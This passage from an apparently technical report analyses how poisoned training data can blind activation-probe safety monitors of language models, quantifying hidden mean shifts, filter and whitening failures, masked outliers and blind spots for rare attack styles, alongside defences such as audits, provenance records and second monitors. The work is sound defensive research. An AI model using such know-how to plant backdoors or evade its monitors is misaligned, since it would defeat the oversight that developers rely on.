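where t sets a safety margin. They prove that clean normal data with variance 1 exceeds this threshold with probability at most 3 exp(−t²/8), as long as t is at least 5, the class has at least 16 examples, and the dimension is no more than 16 times the number of examples. They use t = 10. In the running example this gives a threshold of 11.2, which clean data would exceed less than once in 80,000 samples.

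A higher threshold leaves the attacker more room, but the extra room is limited. As shown earlier, poison that moves the mean by δ adds (1 − ε)δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. Clean activations contribute about 1, so under a threshold T the hidden shift is at most

δ = √(ε(T − 1)/(1 − ε))

The table compares this limit with the shift that poison at distance 64 causes without a filter. The angles show how far a sideways shift of that size turns the probe, ignoring sampling error.

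| Vectors added to a class of 1,000 | No filter | Corrected filter | Filter with unlimited clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 (9°) | 0.32 (5°) | 0.04 (0.5°) |
| 53 | 3.22 (39°) | 0.72 (10°) | 0.15 (2°) |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 53 poisoned vectors make an unprotected probe miss 49% of attacks. With the corrected filter, the probe misses 20%, close to the 18% that a probe trained on clean data misses. The shortage of examples therefore weakens the filter but doesn't make it useless, provided that the variance is 1 in every direction.

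### Uneven variance

In real language models, the variance differs enormously between directions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations appear in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition as a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call massive activations pervasive and trace them to a single coordinate in the input to one of the model's feed-forward networks. That coordinate's position is fixed for a given model.

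Massive activations can concentrate nearly all the variance in one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) recorded activations from the middle layers of ten models reading Wikipedia articles. The direction of greatest variance accounted for 99.9% of the total variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and 70% in Gemma-2-9B. Leaving out the first token reduced the share in Llama to 3%, but in Qwen it was still 99.7%.

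Even a direction with 3% of the total variance has about 130 times the average variance of the other 4,095 directions.

Other studies also find that activations vary mainly in a small part of the available space. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of dimensions if all directions vary equally and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584-dimensional activations, the ratio was 19 at the final layer and 1.02 in the middle of the network. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scaled the activations of six models to length 1 and found that 30 directions still held 40% to 90% of the variance. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026),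 what a single layer of a Llama model adds to the activation lies mostly within 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions.

These measurements describe individual tokens, while a monitoring probe often averages activations over a whole text. Averaging can make a massive activation's contribution depend on text length. If the first token always has the same huge value in some coordinate, that value adds ten times as much to the average for a 20-token prompt as for a 200-token prompt. The averaged coordinate would then vary a great deal between prompts, regardless of their content.

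The sample-size problem is smaller when a few directions dominate. If activations varied equally in 700 directions and not at all in the rest, the largest variance in 1,000 clean examples would be about 3.4 instead of 9.1. But dominant directions also make it hard to choose a threshold. When the variance is unknown, Anderson and Phillips divide all activations by one number so that the average variance is 1. A direction with a share s of the total variance then has a variance of s × d, which exceeds the corrected threshold of 11.2 if s is more than 0.27%. Llama's largest direction has more than ten times that share even without the first token, so the filter would remove clean activations.

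The developer could raise the threshold instead. Suppose that clean activations in the running example have a variance of 200 in one direction and 1 in all the others. A filter that leaves clean data alone must then accept a variance of at least 200. It applies the same limit in every direction, so 5% poison can hide a shift of about

√(0.05 × 200) ≈ 3.2

in a direction where clean activations hardly vary. This is as large as the shift without any filter. The 53 vectors at distance 64 raise the variance along their direction from 1 to about 197, which is below 200, so the filter stops immediately and the probe turns by 39 degrees. The error bound of order σ√ε still holds in this case, but σ is now 14, and the bound allows a shift almost as large as the distance between the classes.

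### When whitening helps

To whiten the data in this example, the developer would divide the dominant coordinate by √200, which gives every direction a variance of 1. The corrected threshold then applies again, and 5% poison can hide a shift of at most 0.72 in whitened coordinates.

The covariance must come from data that the attacker has not touched. If the developer computes it from the poisoned class, whitening disables the filter completely. The 53 vectors raise the variance along their direction to 197, but whitening divides that direction by √197, which reduces its variance to 1, the same as in every other direction. The filter therefore detects nothing.

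A robust covariance estimate would avoid this problem, but it needs much more data than a robust mean. For 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries. One approach robustly estimates the mean of a vector containing the products of pairs of coordinates, but this vector is so long that the shortage of examples becomes far worse. With only 1,000 activations, even the ordinary sample covariance can't be inverted, because at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions have no sample variance.

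Robust estimates of a single number can also fail. Anderson and Phillips considered a robust estimate of the total variance and found that it was often far too low when the poison was hard to detect. Even clean data then exceeded the filters' thresholds, and the filters failed catastrophically. Anderson and Phillips therefore used the ordinary estimate, which tends to be too high because poison inflates it, but this only makes the filters less sensitive.

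### Honest examples that look like poison

A filter flags any small group of examples that lies far from the rest. In a monitor's training data, such a group may be attacks in an uncommon language, attacks with unusual wording, or difficult cases that experts added on purpose. If a group makes up 2% of a class and its mean lies a distance m from the mean of the rest, it adds about 0.02m² to the variance along the line between the two means. With 1,000 examples per class, the corrected filter reacts once m exceeds about 23. With unlimited data, it would react at about 3.5, which is less than the distance between attacks and harmless texts. More data therefore makes the filter more likely to remove legitimate groups as well as poison.

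For example, suppose 20 of the 1,000 attack prompts use a criminal slang that no harmless prompt in the data contains. Ordinary attacks lie 4 from the harmless mean along the concept direction. The slang attacks lie only 1 away along that direction, but 30 away along a second direction that represents the slang. They raise the variance along the second direction to about 19, so the corrected filter removes them. The table shows the results for a difference-of-means probe at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring sampling error.

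| Training data | Ordinary attacks missed | Slang attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 19% | 1% |
| After the filter removes the slang attacks | 18% | 98% |

In a test on ordinary attacks, the filter would appear to have slightly improved the probe. The unfiltered probe would also flag harmless texts that contain the slang, but a developer can find and correct those false positives more easily than missed attacks.

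The positions of the activations do not show whether the 20 slang attacks are genuine, because an attacker could produce a similar group by labelling 20 harmless slang texts as attacks. Even when a filter works as intended, the theory allows it to remove up to half as many clean examples as the attacker planted. With 5% poison in a class of 1,000, that is 25 clean examples, enough to include all 20 slang attacks. The stopping rule that improved quantum entropy scoring on real data has the same weakness, because at τ = 1% its limit of 2τ is also 20 examples.

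A robust estimator can do better on standard tests by removing honest examples. In one simulation, Anderson and Phillips drew clean data from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces far more extreme values than a normal distribution. Several robust methods, including the filter, came closer to the true mean than the average of all the clean examples did. Extreme examples add noise to a mean, so discarding some of them can improve the estimate. But in a monitor's training data, those examples may be attacks that the monitor would fail to recognise if it were trained without them.

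Poison that resembles the concept creates a related problem. If the poisoned examples lie closer to the Lee–Valiant estimator's preliminary centre than the genuine ones do, the estimator removes only genuine examples. When 200 of 1,000 examples are poisoned and the estimator removes the farthest 200, the poisoned share rises from 20% to 25%. With 400 poisoned examples and 400 removals, it rises from 40% to 67%. Anderson and colleagues saw a milder version of this when the estimator discarded genuine wealth-seeking examples and kept power-seeking ones.

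### Small errors that do serious harm

Guarantees for the class means limit the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between each estimated mean and the true one. How far an error turns the probe also depends on the distance between the classes. An error of 0.64 perpendicular to the line between the class means turns the probe by 9 degrees if the means are 4 apart, but by 33 degrees if they are 1 apart.

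Classes whose means are close together can still be easy to separate if activations vary little along the line between the means. Suppose the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation along that line is 0.25. The classes are then 4 standard deviations apart, as in the running example, and a clean probe is 97.7% accurate. A sideways error of 0.64 in a direction with variance 1 reduces accuracy to 77%.

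Turning the probe by the same angle can also have very different effects depending on the direction of the turn. In every row of the next table, the class means are 4 apart along a direction with variance 1, poison has shifted one mean sideways by 0.32, and the probe turns by 5 degrees.

| Clean variance along the shift | Accuracy at the best threshold | Attacks missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
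| 1 | 97.7% | 18% |
| 50 | 95.9% | 35% |
| 200 | 90.7% | 67% |

A shift into a direction of high variance adds noise to every score. Sampling error has the same effect without an attacker. With 1,000 examples per class, the difference of means is typically off by 0.63 in a direction with variance 200. Together with the usual sampling error in the other directions, this lowers the accuracy of a clean difference-of-means probe from 95% to about 78%. Sampling error may be one reason difference-of-means probes were less accurate than logistic ones in the comparison by Gao and colleagues.

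As shown earlier, a shift in a low-variance direction barely lowers accuracy on ordinary texts but can make the probe misjudge texts with an unusual feature. For example, deleting the slang attacks from the training data changes the class mean by only 0.6, but the probe goes from catching nearly all such attacks to missing nearly all of them.

Diakonikolas and Kane note that their algorithms typically also achieve a small Mahalanobis error, which divides the error in each direction by the standard deviation there. This protects a probe only if the developer also trains it in whitened coordinates. Suppose the attacker places 53 vectors at a distance of 64 along the direction with variance 200. The class mean shifts by 3.2 in the original coordinates but only by 0.23 in whitened ones. The vectors raise the whitened variance from 1 to about 2, so the filter keeps them. A difference-of-means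 probe trained in the original coordinates would be 57% accurate, while one trained in whitened coordinates would turn by only 3 degrees.

### Removing the dominant directions

Where one direction holds most of the variance, the simplest remedy is to remove it. Delisle and Tan did this for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They subtracted the component along the direction of greatest variance before training and added it back to the output. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of the 50 most important learned directions reappeared when they retrained the autoencoders from a different random start. With the dominant direction removed, 73% to 99.5% reappeared. They did not test probes or poisoned data.

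The developer can subtract the dominant component from the activation before passing it to the probe. This does not affect the model, because it changes only the probe's copy of the activation. In models like Llama, leaving out the first token may achieve much of the same effect with no extra work.

Removing a dominant direction can also remove information that the probe needs. Quemy found little risk of this in the final layer of GPT-2, where two directions held 90% of the variance and removing the variation along them did not worsen next-token prediction. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen models, however, the high-variance directions roughly coincided with those that matter for prediction. One removal may also not be enough. If 30 directions hold 40% of the variance, they average 1.3% each, which is still about five times the share that the corrected filter tolerates in the running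 example.

### Using fewer dimensions

Projecting activations onto a few directions reduces both how far an attacker can shift the class mean undetected and the number of examples needed. With 50 directions of variance 1, clean activations lie about 7 from their class mean, give or take 0.7, so a vector at distance 64 is easy to detect. If the attacker keeps 53 vectors at the typical distance of 7, they shift the mean by only 0.36, even without a filter. A corrected filter would lower the limit to 0.27. Poison in the discarded directions has no effect on the probe.

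Choosing the directions is the hard part. In the running example, fifty random directions would preserve only about a ninth of the distance between the class means and reduce accuracy to 59%. The directions of greatest variance can be a poor choice too. When Quemy projected the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B onto the 32 directions of greatest variance, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 7 to 219. Six models from three families needed 70% to 90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of its original value.

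A probe's task is easier than predicting the next token. In the same study, about six well-chosen coordinates captured the model's own uncertainty, while capturing its full predictions took hundreds. A monitor may therefore need only a few directions if the developer can choose them with trusted labelled examples. If poisoned data influences the choice, the attacker can get their own direction included.

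Projection again tends to work worst on rare inputs. In Quemy's tests, GPT-2 could still predict 34% of tokens nearly as well as before with only eight coordinates, but 39% needed more than 128, and rare tokens were much more likely to be in the second group. These tests covered language modelling, not attack detection, but they suggest that a projection that works well on common texts may lose what distinguishes unusual ones.

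### Estimating the covariance from trusted texts

The attacker cannot influence a whitening covariance estimated from trusted texts, but the developer needs many such texts to estimate the variance well in every direction. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, estimates from 41,000 trusted texts in 4,096 dimensions range from 0.47 to 1.73. With 410,000 texts, the range narrows to 0.81–1.21. A large company could collect that many harmless texts, but not that many verified attacks.

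Rescaling only the dominant directions requires much less trusted data. Once the developer has fixed a direction, 500 trusted texts are enough to estimate its variance to within about 6% if the data is normally distributed. Massive activations suit this method because they stay in the same coordinates for a given model and barely depend on the text. The developer can locate them with any clean text, then measure their variance on a separate sample.

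Harmless texts can stand in for attacks only if both vary in similar ways. If attacks differ widely in a technical respect that seldom comes up in ordinary conversation, the trusted covariance will show almost no variance along the corresponding direction. Whitening will then magnify the differences between honest attacks, and the filter may delete them. If the slang direction in the earlier example had a trusted variance of 0.01, the slang attacks would be 300 standard deviations away instead of 30. The same magnification exposes a planted backdoor, so the developer can't get the protection without putting rare examples at risk.

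### Choosing a stronger penalty

The penalty in ridge regression also affects how much damage uneven variance does. Leaving out sampling error and the poison's own effect on the covariance, ridge regression multiplies a shift in the class mean along a direction with variance σ² by a factor proportional to

1/(σ² + λ/N)

where N is the number of examples. The table compares this factor for a rarely used direction and a dominant one with the factor for a direction with variance 1.

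| Penalty per example, λ/N | Variance 0.01 | Variance 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A weak penalty almost removes the influence of the dominant direction, but it magnifies shifts in rarely used directions tenfold, which helps an attacker plant a backdoor. A very strong penalty avoids this magnification, but it makes the probe behave like a difference of means, so noise from the dominant direction comes back. The middle value limits both problems in this example. The best value depends on the variances of the particular model and layer, so a developer can't simply copy the penalty from another probe.

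Choosing the penalty by validation accuracy only partly solves the problem. Ordinary validation texts all vary along a dominant direction, so noise from that direction shows up in validation accuracy. But a direction that matters only for rare texts has little effect on accuracy for ordinary ones, so the penalty with the best validation accuracy may leave the backdoor in place.

### Filtering known groups separately

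A developer who knows which examples belong to an unusual group can filter that group separately, so that its examples aren't deleted merely for differing from the rest. This requires trusted group labels, and small groups make the shortage of examples much worse.

Suppose an attacker adds two vectors at distance 64 to a group of 20 honest examples. These vectors move the group's mean by 5.8 and raise the largest variance to about 340. The longer version of Anderson and Phillips's threshold formula, which covers groups this small, gives a threshold of about 400, so the filter lets both poisoned vectors through. Twenty honest examples in 4,096 dimensions are too few for the filter to distinguish a planted pair from chance variation.

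## Checking a probe whose training data may be tampered with

A developer can look for poison directly by reading training examples, testing the probe on trusted texts, or measuring how much its outputs depend on a few examples. These checks don't require assumptions about how activations are distributed, but each misses some kinds of poison.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose a training set of N examples contains k poisoned ones, and a reviewer reads m examples chosen at random. Any given poisoned example escapes the sample with probability 1 − m/N. If k is much smaller than N, these events are almost independent, so

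P(the sample contains poison) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If 32 of 33,000 training examples are poisoned, which is about what it took to backdoor a fine-tuned safety classifier, a reviewer who reads 100 examples has a 9% chance of finding at least one poisoned example. Reading 1,000 raises the chance to about 63%, and reaching 95% requires reading about 2,950. With 32 poisoned examples in a set the size of the Gemini training set (3,175 examples), reading 285 is enough for a 95% chance. The share of the set a reviewer has to read for that chance depends only on the number of poisoned examples. It is 9% for 32 poisoned examples and 45% for five.

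The reviewer must also recognise the poison. If they recognise a poisoned example only a quarter of the time, the chance of finding one among 1,000 reviewed examples falls from 63% to 22%. An attack prompt labelled "harmless" is easy to spot, but a correctly labelled attack prompt that the attacker chose for an unusual phrase looks like any other example. To catch edits to stored activations, the developer should recompute the activations from the texts and compare them with the stored ones.

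Finding one poisoned example helps a lot, because the developer can then read everything else from the same source. Reading a random sample is an inefficient way to check small groups of examples. A random tenth of the Gemini training set would contain about four of its 41 multi-turn attacks, but a reviewer could read all 41 in an afternoon.

### Why overall accuracy hides a blind spot

Suppose a subgroup makes up a share β of the test set. If poisoned training data makes the classifier misclassify every example in the subgroup and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by β times its previous accuracy on the subgroup, which is at most β. This bound holds for any classifier and any such attack.

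In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) poisoned the training data of a neural network that recognises vehicles by their sound. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84% were cars and 2.7% trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the dataset. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, but the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs.

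The percentage of flipped labels makes the attack look smaller than it was. The training data had only about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips changed 26% of the class. Accuracy was also a weak test, because a classifier that labels everything "car" would score 84%. Some of the figures are rough, too. The largest attack supposedly flipped 192 truck labels, which is more than the number of trucks in the training data.

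A monitor's detection rate can hide a blind spot in the same way. If 20 of 1,000 test attacks use a particular slang, missing all of them lowers the detection rate by at most 2 points. A detection rate of 82% measured on 1,000 attacks already varies by about 1.2 points between samples, so few developers would investigate a drop that small.

Testing each subgroup separately on a trusted set solves this problem with few examples. In an earlier calculation, poison about an unrelated concept made a probe miss 57% of the attacks containing that concept, while a clean probe missed 18%. With 20 trusted attacks of this kind, the developer would see about 11 misses, compared with about 4 for a clean probe. The developer should use the deployment threshold, because AUROC can stay high while the number of missed attacks rises.

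The developer first has to think of the subgroup to check. According to Dahme, per-class results reveal label flips but not backdoors, because the network behaves normally in a test without the trigger. His own backdoor was an exception. He added a bright patch to the spectrograms of the mislabelled trucks, but the network misclassified 94.9% of test trucks with or without the patch, probably because so few correctly labelled trucks remained in the training data.

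Triggers are easier to search for when the probe is linear, because a phrase changes the score by roughly the same amount in every text. The developer can insert a phrase into a few texts and measure the average drop in the score. Trying every word in a vocabulary of 50,000 is feasible, but there are 2.5 billion pairs of words, and a trigger can also be a writing style.

### Finding the examples that decide an answer

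A removal audit searches for the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes a result. The result can be the probe's answer on one text, or whether the probe's direction has a positive or negative component along another direction e. If removing very few examples changes the result, the developer should read those examples.

For a difference-of-means probe, the search is mostly sorting. Each training activation contributes separately to a text's score, and the developer removes the largest contributions first. In the running example, removing about 53 of the 2,000 clean examples changes the probe's answer on a typical positive text. Flipping labels changes it after only 24 examples, because a flip both removes a contribution and adds its opposite. Nobody has tampered with this data, so a removal set of 2.7% is not evidence of poisoning. The developer has to compare the set's size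 with the usual size for trusted texts.

*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) uses influence functions for logistic regression. The method estimates how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability for a text, sorts the examples by this estimate, and adds up the estimates until the total change would move the prediction across the decision threshold. An improved version then approximates the classifier without those examples, recalculates their influence, and looks for a smaller set among them. It stops after 2.3 passes on average. The table shows the improved version's results for penalised logistic regression on BERT features.

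| Task | Texts for which it found a set | Texts whose answer changed after retraining | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Essay grades | 9% | 8% | 135 |
| Emotions | 83% | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech | 53% | 44% | 239 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 90% | 68% | 569 |

For tweets, about a quarter of the sets the search found did not change the prediction, and when the search finds nothing, a suitable set may still exist. But the results show things that the predicted probability alone doesn't. Some confident predictions depended on only a few training examples, and one film review was misclassified because of a single training review with similar vocabulary.

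In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) search for training labels to change, rather than examples to remove, in order to reverse a prediction. They report that changing fewer than 2% of the labels was always enough. The number of changes needed was closely related to the amount of label noise in the training set, so an unusually low number may indicate bad labels.

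### How influential examples escape the search

The most damaging examples can have almost no measured influence. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) fitted a line to 1,000 points with a downward slope of about −1, plus one point a million units away in both coordinates. That point changed the fitted slope to almost +1. In linear regression, an example's influence is proportional to its residual, the gap between its value and the fitted line. The line passed almost exactly through the distant point, so the point's influence was close to zero, and a search based on influence suggested removing an ordinary point instead.

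Calculating the exact effect of removing each point fixes this case but fails for a cluster of outliers. Huang and colleagues placed ten outliers together, which changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Removing one outlier has little effect because the other nine keep the fitted line almost unchanged, so a search that adds up individual effects returned a mixture of outliers and ordinary points. Statisticians call this masking. An attacker who plants several copies of one activation causes it without extra effort.

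A greedy search removes the example with the largest exact effect, refits, and repeats. It was the only method that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests, on both artificial and real data. But those tests used data that could arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues also describe contrived datasets on which greedy searches fail, and a poisoner could try to create one. Rubinstein and Hopkins present attacks that a search using ordinary influence functions would miss but one using their corrected version would catch.

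### Proving that no small set exists

If a search finds a set of 50 decisive examples, a different set of ten might also have been enough. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) notes that a found set gives only an upper limit on the smallest number needed. Checking every possible set would take too long. According to Huang and colleagues, trying every set of 16 among 16,500 examples would take more than 10⁴⁶ years at one second per fit.

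Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, prove lower limits for least squares without a penalty. They rescale the data so that XᵀX is the identity matrix. If rᵢ is the residual of example i, removing a set T changes the weights by

(I − M)⁻¹ Σ rᵢxᵢ

where the sum runs over T and M is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over T. Without the inverse, the largest possible change along e would be easy to find by sorting the values rᵢ(xᵢ·e). The inverse adds a correction, which for any set of k examples is at most

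BC / (1 − A)

as long as A is below 1. Here A, B and C are upper limits on the largest eigenvalue of M, the length of Σ rᵢxᵢ and the length of Me. A computer gets all three from the inner products between examples, without trying any sets. The result holds for any dataset, however strange.

They applied an extended version to a study of economic statistics with 3,895 observations and 209 variables. Earlier algorithms had found 110 observations, 2.8% of the data, whose removal reverses the study's conclusion. Using the new method, they proved that removing 0.7% or less cannot reverse it. In many of the 14 regressions they checked, the lower limit on how much data must be removed to reverse the conclusion was within a factor of two or three of the known upper limit.

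The method doesn't suit most probes in its current form. It requires at least as many examples as dimensions, and its limits are close together only when there are many more examples than dimensions. The software handles about 30,000 examples and 1,000 dimensions on one processor core, and the method doesn't yet cover logistic regression. A developer with 2,000 examples could bring them within the method's range by first projecting the activations onto 50 trusted directions.

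The bound can in principle also be applied to ridge regression, which has the same solution as least squares with d extra examples, one along each coordinate, each with length √λ and target value 0. A guarantee against removing any k examples from this larger set also covers removing any k real ones. But when the penalty is weak and there are few real examples, each one almost determines its own fitted score, so A soon exceeds 1 and the bound fails.

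Even a perfect removal audit cannot find examples that an attacker deleted, and it cannot distinguish poison from a few honest examples that are the only ones of their kind.

### Comparing probes from separate sources

If the training data comes from several sources, the developer can train one probe on each and compare the probes' answers on the same texts. Poison in one source then shows up as disagreement about a particular kind of text. Like the voting schemes described earlier, this method relies on training the probes on separate data, but the developer examines the disagreements instead of combining the answers into a vote.

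Comparing the probe directions is less useful. In the running example, sampling error alone would put two difference-of-means probes trained on separate clean halves of the data about 60 degrees apart.

Probes trained on two untampered sources can also disagree. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. With existing rather than generated data, the median AUROC was 0.87 for detecting high-stakes situations but 0.59 for detecting whether a reply follows the user's instruction, where 0.5 is guessing. Disagreement between two instruction probes would therefore be weak evidence of tampering unless their sources cover the same kinds of conversation. If the same language model labelled both sources, the probes may agree because they learned the same mistakes.

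### Auditing the labels

A label audit looks for examples whose labels do not fit their position among the other activations. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied which representation such an audit should use. They used an attack that flips 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in the CIFAR-10 photograph dataset without changing any image. A network trained on these labels classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the picture.

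One of their audits scores each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. They changed only the features used to find the neighbours. For an attack that makes dogs look like cats, the AUROC for separating flipped labels from correct ones was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network, hardly better than chance. It was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, an existing image network trained without these labels. A network of the same design as the poisoned one reached 0.995 when trained on correct labels, so the poisoned network's low score came from training on the flipped labels, which had moved the mislabelled images close to images of the class they were labelled as.

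A second audit compares each image's features with the average for every class, calculated after dropping the 20% of that class farthest from a provisional average. Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images, retrained the network, and compared the results with those of SPECTRE, a defence that applies robust estimation and quantum entropy scoring to the poisoned network's features.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
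|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Good detection scores did not guarantee a safe network. For the dog attack, a standard method for finding label errors had a slightly higher AUROC than the class averages (0.959 against 0.951). But after the same number of deletions, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time with the standard method, compared with 26% with the class averages. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but only the top-ranked examples are deleted.

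An attacker who knew about the class-average audit did much better by choosing flips that scored low on it. That audit found only 1.4% of them. The neighbour audit found 58.5% of the same flips, but switching to it did not clearly make the retrained network safer. The tests also covered only one dataset, containing the kind of photographs that DINOv2 already represents very well.

Probes are in the better position in this experiment because the monitored model computes the activations without seeing the probe's labels. But the activations may group texts by subject more than by harmfulness, in which case a dangerous chemistry question has harmless chemistry questions as neighbours. The number of dimensions also affects how well the neighbour check works. In the running example, a rough calculation gives the neighbour check an AUROC of about 0.8 for detecting randomly flipped labels, while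 comparison with the class means reaches about 0.99.

Label audits are not designed to find poisoned examples whose labels look correct. The ten sideways vectors in the running example are in the same spot and share a label, so each has nine neighbours with the same label. In an audit that compares neighbours' labels, they would look more trustworthy than a typical clean example.

### A small set or a large one

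A developer who wants to read every training example needs to know how small the training set can be. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the conversations, and the probes took the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT as input.

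When the prompts described the test conversations, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.06 for the probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and by 0.08 to 0.21 for instruction probes. Checkervarty also measured how many examples gave a probe half its total improvement. The median was 22 for each of the first two concepts and 164 for instructions.

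The difference came mostly from how many kinds of conversation the examples had to cover. Whatever the concept, a probe needed about 7 to 11 generated examples of each kind to make half of its improvement. Examples of one kind of high-stakes conversation also taught the probe about the others, but it had to learn different kinds of instruction failure more or less separately. The study did not involve poisoning, but it suggests that some monitors could realistically be trained on a set small enough for someone to read in full. At three minutes per example, reading 80 examples would take four hours, 590 would take about 30 hours, and 33,000 would take 1,650 hours.

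Each poisoned example that a reviewer misses does more damage in a small training set. One vector at distance 64 moves the mean of a class of 40 examples by 1.6, but moves the mean of a class of 1,000 by only 0.06. A larger set dilutes the poison only if the extra data is clean. If the attacker controls 1% of the source, collecting ten times as much data also collects ten times as much poison. Even clean data may not help against a backdoor in a direction along which that data barely varies.

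For a concept like high-stakes situations, a small training set that two people have read in full therefore seems safer than a large one that nobody has read, as long as it includes every important kind of text. Random selection would not ensure this, since eighty examples drawn at random from the Gemini training set would contain about one multi-turn attack. Checkervarty's results are also in AUROC, so a developer should check how many attacks the smaller probe misses at a strict threshold before relying on it.

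The developer needs thousands of harmless texts to set the threshold, because measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes that many. But the developer only has to read the few with the highest scores, because only those affect the threshold.

### Protecting the data and adding a second monitor

Access controls aim to prevent tampering. A developer can require a second person to approve changes to texts, labels, prompt templates and stored activations, and keep a log that nobody can edit. The developer should also keep a provenance record for each example, showing who or what wrote it, which prompt and model version generated it, and who labelled it. The developer can then cap the share of examples from any one source, and retrain the probe without a source that turns out to be bad.

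Dahme proposes adding a cryptographic check to this. A hash function turns a file into a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For each example, the developer hashes its identifier, label, original file and computed features together, then combines the hashes in pairs, in a structure called a Merkle tree, until one code remains for the whole dataset. The developer signs this final code, and the training program will not start if the data no longer matches it. Checking one example among 33,000 takes only about 15 further hashes.

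Hashing a probe's features would protect the stored activations. But a signature only proves that the data has not changed since someone signed it, so wrong labels from a compromised labelling company would still receive a valid signature. Dahme lists such a company among the possible attackers, yet calls cryptographic controls the only reliable defence against his attacks.

A second monitor can reveal poisoning that all these checks have missed, if its training data, labels and staff are separate from the first monitor's. If two monitors each miss 18% of attacks and their errors are independent, both will miss about 3%, though in practice they are likely to make errors on the same difficult texts.

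In a cascade, the second monitor normally checks only exchanges that the first flagged, so the developer must also send it a random sample of the rest. If the sample is 1% and attackers send 300 harmful exchanges through a blind spot in the first monitor, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If the second monitor detects 80% of such exchanges, the chance of an alarm is 91%. By then most of the 300 have received an answer, but the developer knows what kind of text to look for in the training data.
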